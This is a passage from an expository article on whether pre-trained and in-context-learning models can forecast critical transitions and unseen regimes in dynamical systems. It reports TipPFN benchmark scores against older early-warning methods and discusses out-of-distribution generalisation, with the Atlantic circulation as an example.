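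Pre-trained models did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch in 37.5% of architecture-equation pairs. Larger pre-trained models did worse than smaller ones in a quarter of the comparisons. Training data with more complex cases reduced the error under familiar conditions but increased the relative loss under unfamiliar ones.

None of this involves tipping, because the benchmark changes the dynamics only by skipping frames of a simulation, which leaves its attractors unchanged. If models already do poorly at a different frame rate, there is little reason to expect them to do well on a different attractor, but the benchmark does not test this directly.

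### Pre-trained models at tipping points

Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* with TipPFN, a transformer trained on about 3.7 million simulated tasks. Each task embeds a fold, Hopf or transcritical bifurcation in a larger random system. The model estimates from a short recording how far the control parameter is from its critical value. The user can also provide context from up to three other runs of the same system, marked with their distance to the critical value, such as one that tipped and one that didn't.

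Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a run that is about to tip as riskier than one that isn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | TipPFN alone | TipPFN with two example runs | Rising variance | Bury's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fold | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Atlantic model, bifurcation | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Atlantic model, rate-induced | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
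| Compost model, rate-induced | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Water-flea extinction | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

TipPFN's training data contained no rate-induced tipping. Without example runs, TipPFN ranked most pairs of runs from the Atlantic model the wrong way round, as did the older methods. Two example runs raised its score to 0.91, a large gain, but the examples can include the event that TipPFN has to predict. Researchers can record such examples in a laboratory by letting a population of water fleas die out several times, but there is only one Atlantic, so its example runs would have to come from climate models.

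The comparison also somewhat favours TipPFN. On the simulated systems, it receives extra variables that respond directly to the forcing, as Sevinchan and colleagues acknowledge, while the older methods receive only the main variable. Bury's classifier also needs series of at least 500 points, so the group had to stretch or pad much shorter ones. On seizures, a standard example of a dangerous regime change, every method performed close to chance.

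TipPFN estimates the distance to a critical value but doesn't predict the regime beyond it. DynaMix can generate a whole regime, but only one that appears in its context. Durstewitz and colleagues suggest combining these abilities by adding simulated tipping points to the training data of models that generate dynamics. So far this seems to be only a proposal.

### When broad training makes a regime familiar

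If the training set includes enough systems that tip, it may already contain regimes similar to the one never observed in the test system. The simplest case is a training set that contains the test system itself. Panda, for instance, had trained on variants of the systems in the DynaMix comparison, so it was not forecasting entirely new systems.

Suppose a model has trained on thousands of landscapes with friction, and its context shows a ball settling into the right-hand valley of a new but similar landscape. If 80% of the training landscapes with similar recordings had a second valley, a well-calibrated model would predict one with 80% probability. Training on similar systems restores overlap at the level of systems, much as Pesaran's method for structural breaks does at the level of regimes.

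Theorem 4.2 still applies to the individual case, because the true law and a patched one can produce the same context. Pre-training determines which of the two the model favours. That choice is good on average if the new system comes from the population the model trained on, but a recording from the right-hand basin can't show that the system does.

Some models generalise beyond the population they trained on. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the context. Each rule corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training rules all lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction. When this angle was small, the models failed on rules outside it. Once it reached about 120°, they handled every direction equally well, including the one opposite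 the fixed direction. A method that used the training range as a strict prior would have failed on directions outside that range.

In ten dimensions, the directions within 120° of a fixed one make up about 94% of the total, so at this threshold the models had seen nearly all of them. The missing rules were also linear, like all the others. Generalising to them is closer to predicting the mirrored Duffing basin than to predicting that a neuron will start to spike. Goddard and colleagues argue that there will always be new tasks, in response to the view that a large enough training set leaves nothing out of distribution.

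For the Atlantic, a broad training set would have to consist mainly of climate simulations. Some of these show a complete collapse, some a partial one and some a gradual weakening, and their critical values differ widely. A network trained on all of them could weight these outcomes by how closely each simulation matches the observed record. But Lohmann notes that researchers can't validate such forecasts on earlier events, as they can with earthquakes or market crashes. If every simulation misrepresents the same process in the deep ocean, training on more of them will make the network's predictions more confident but not more accurate.
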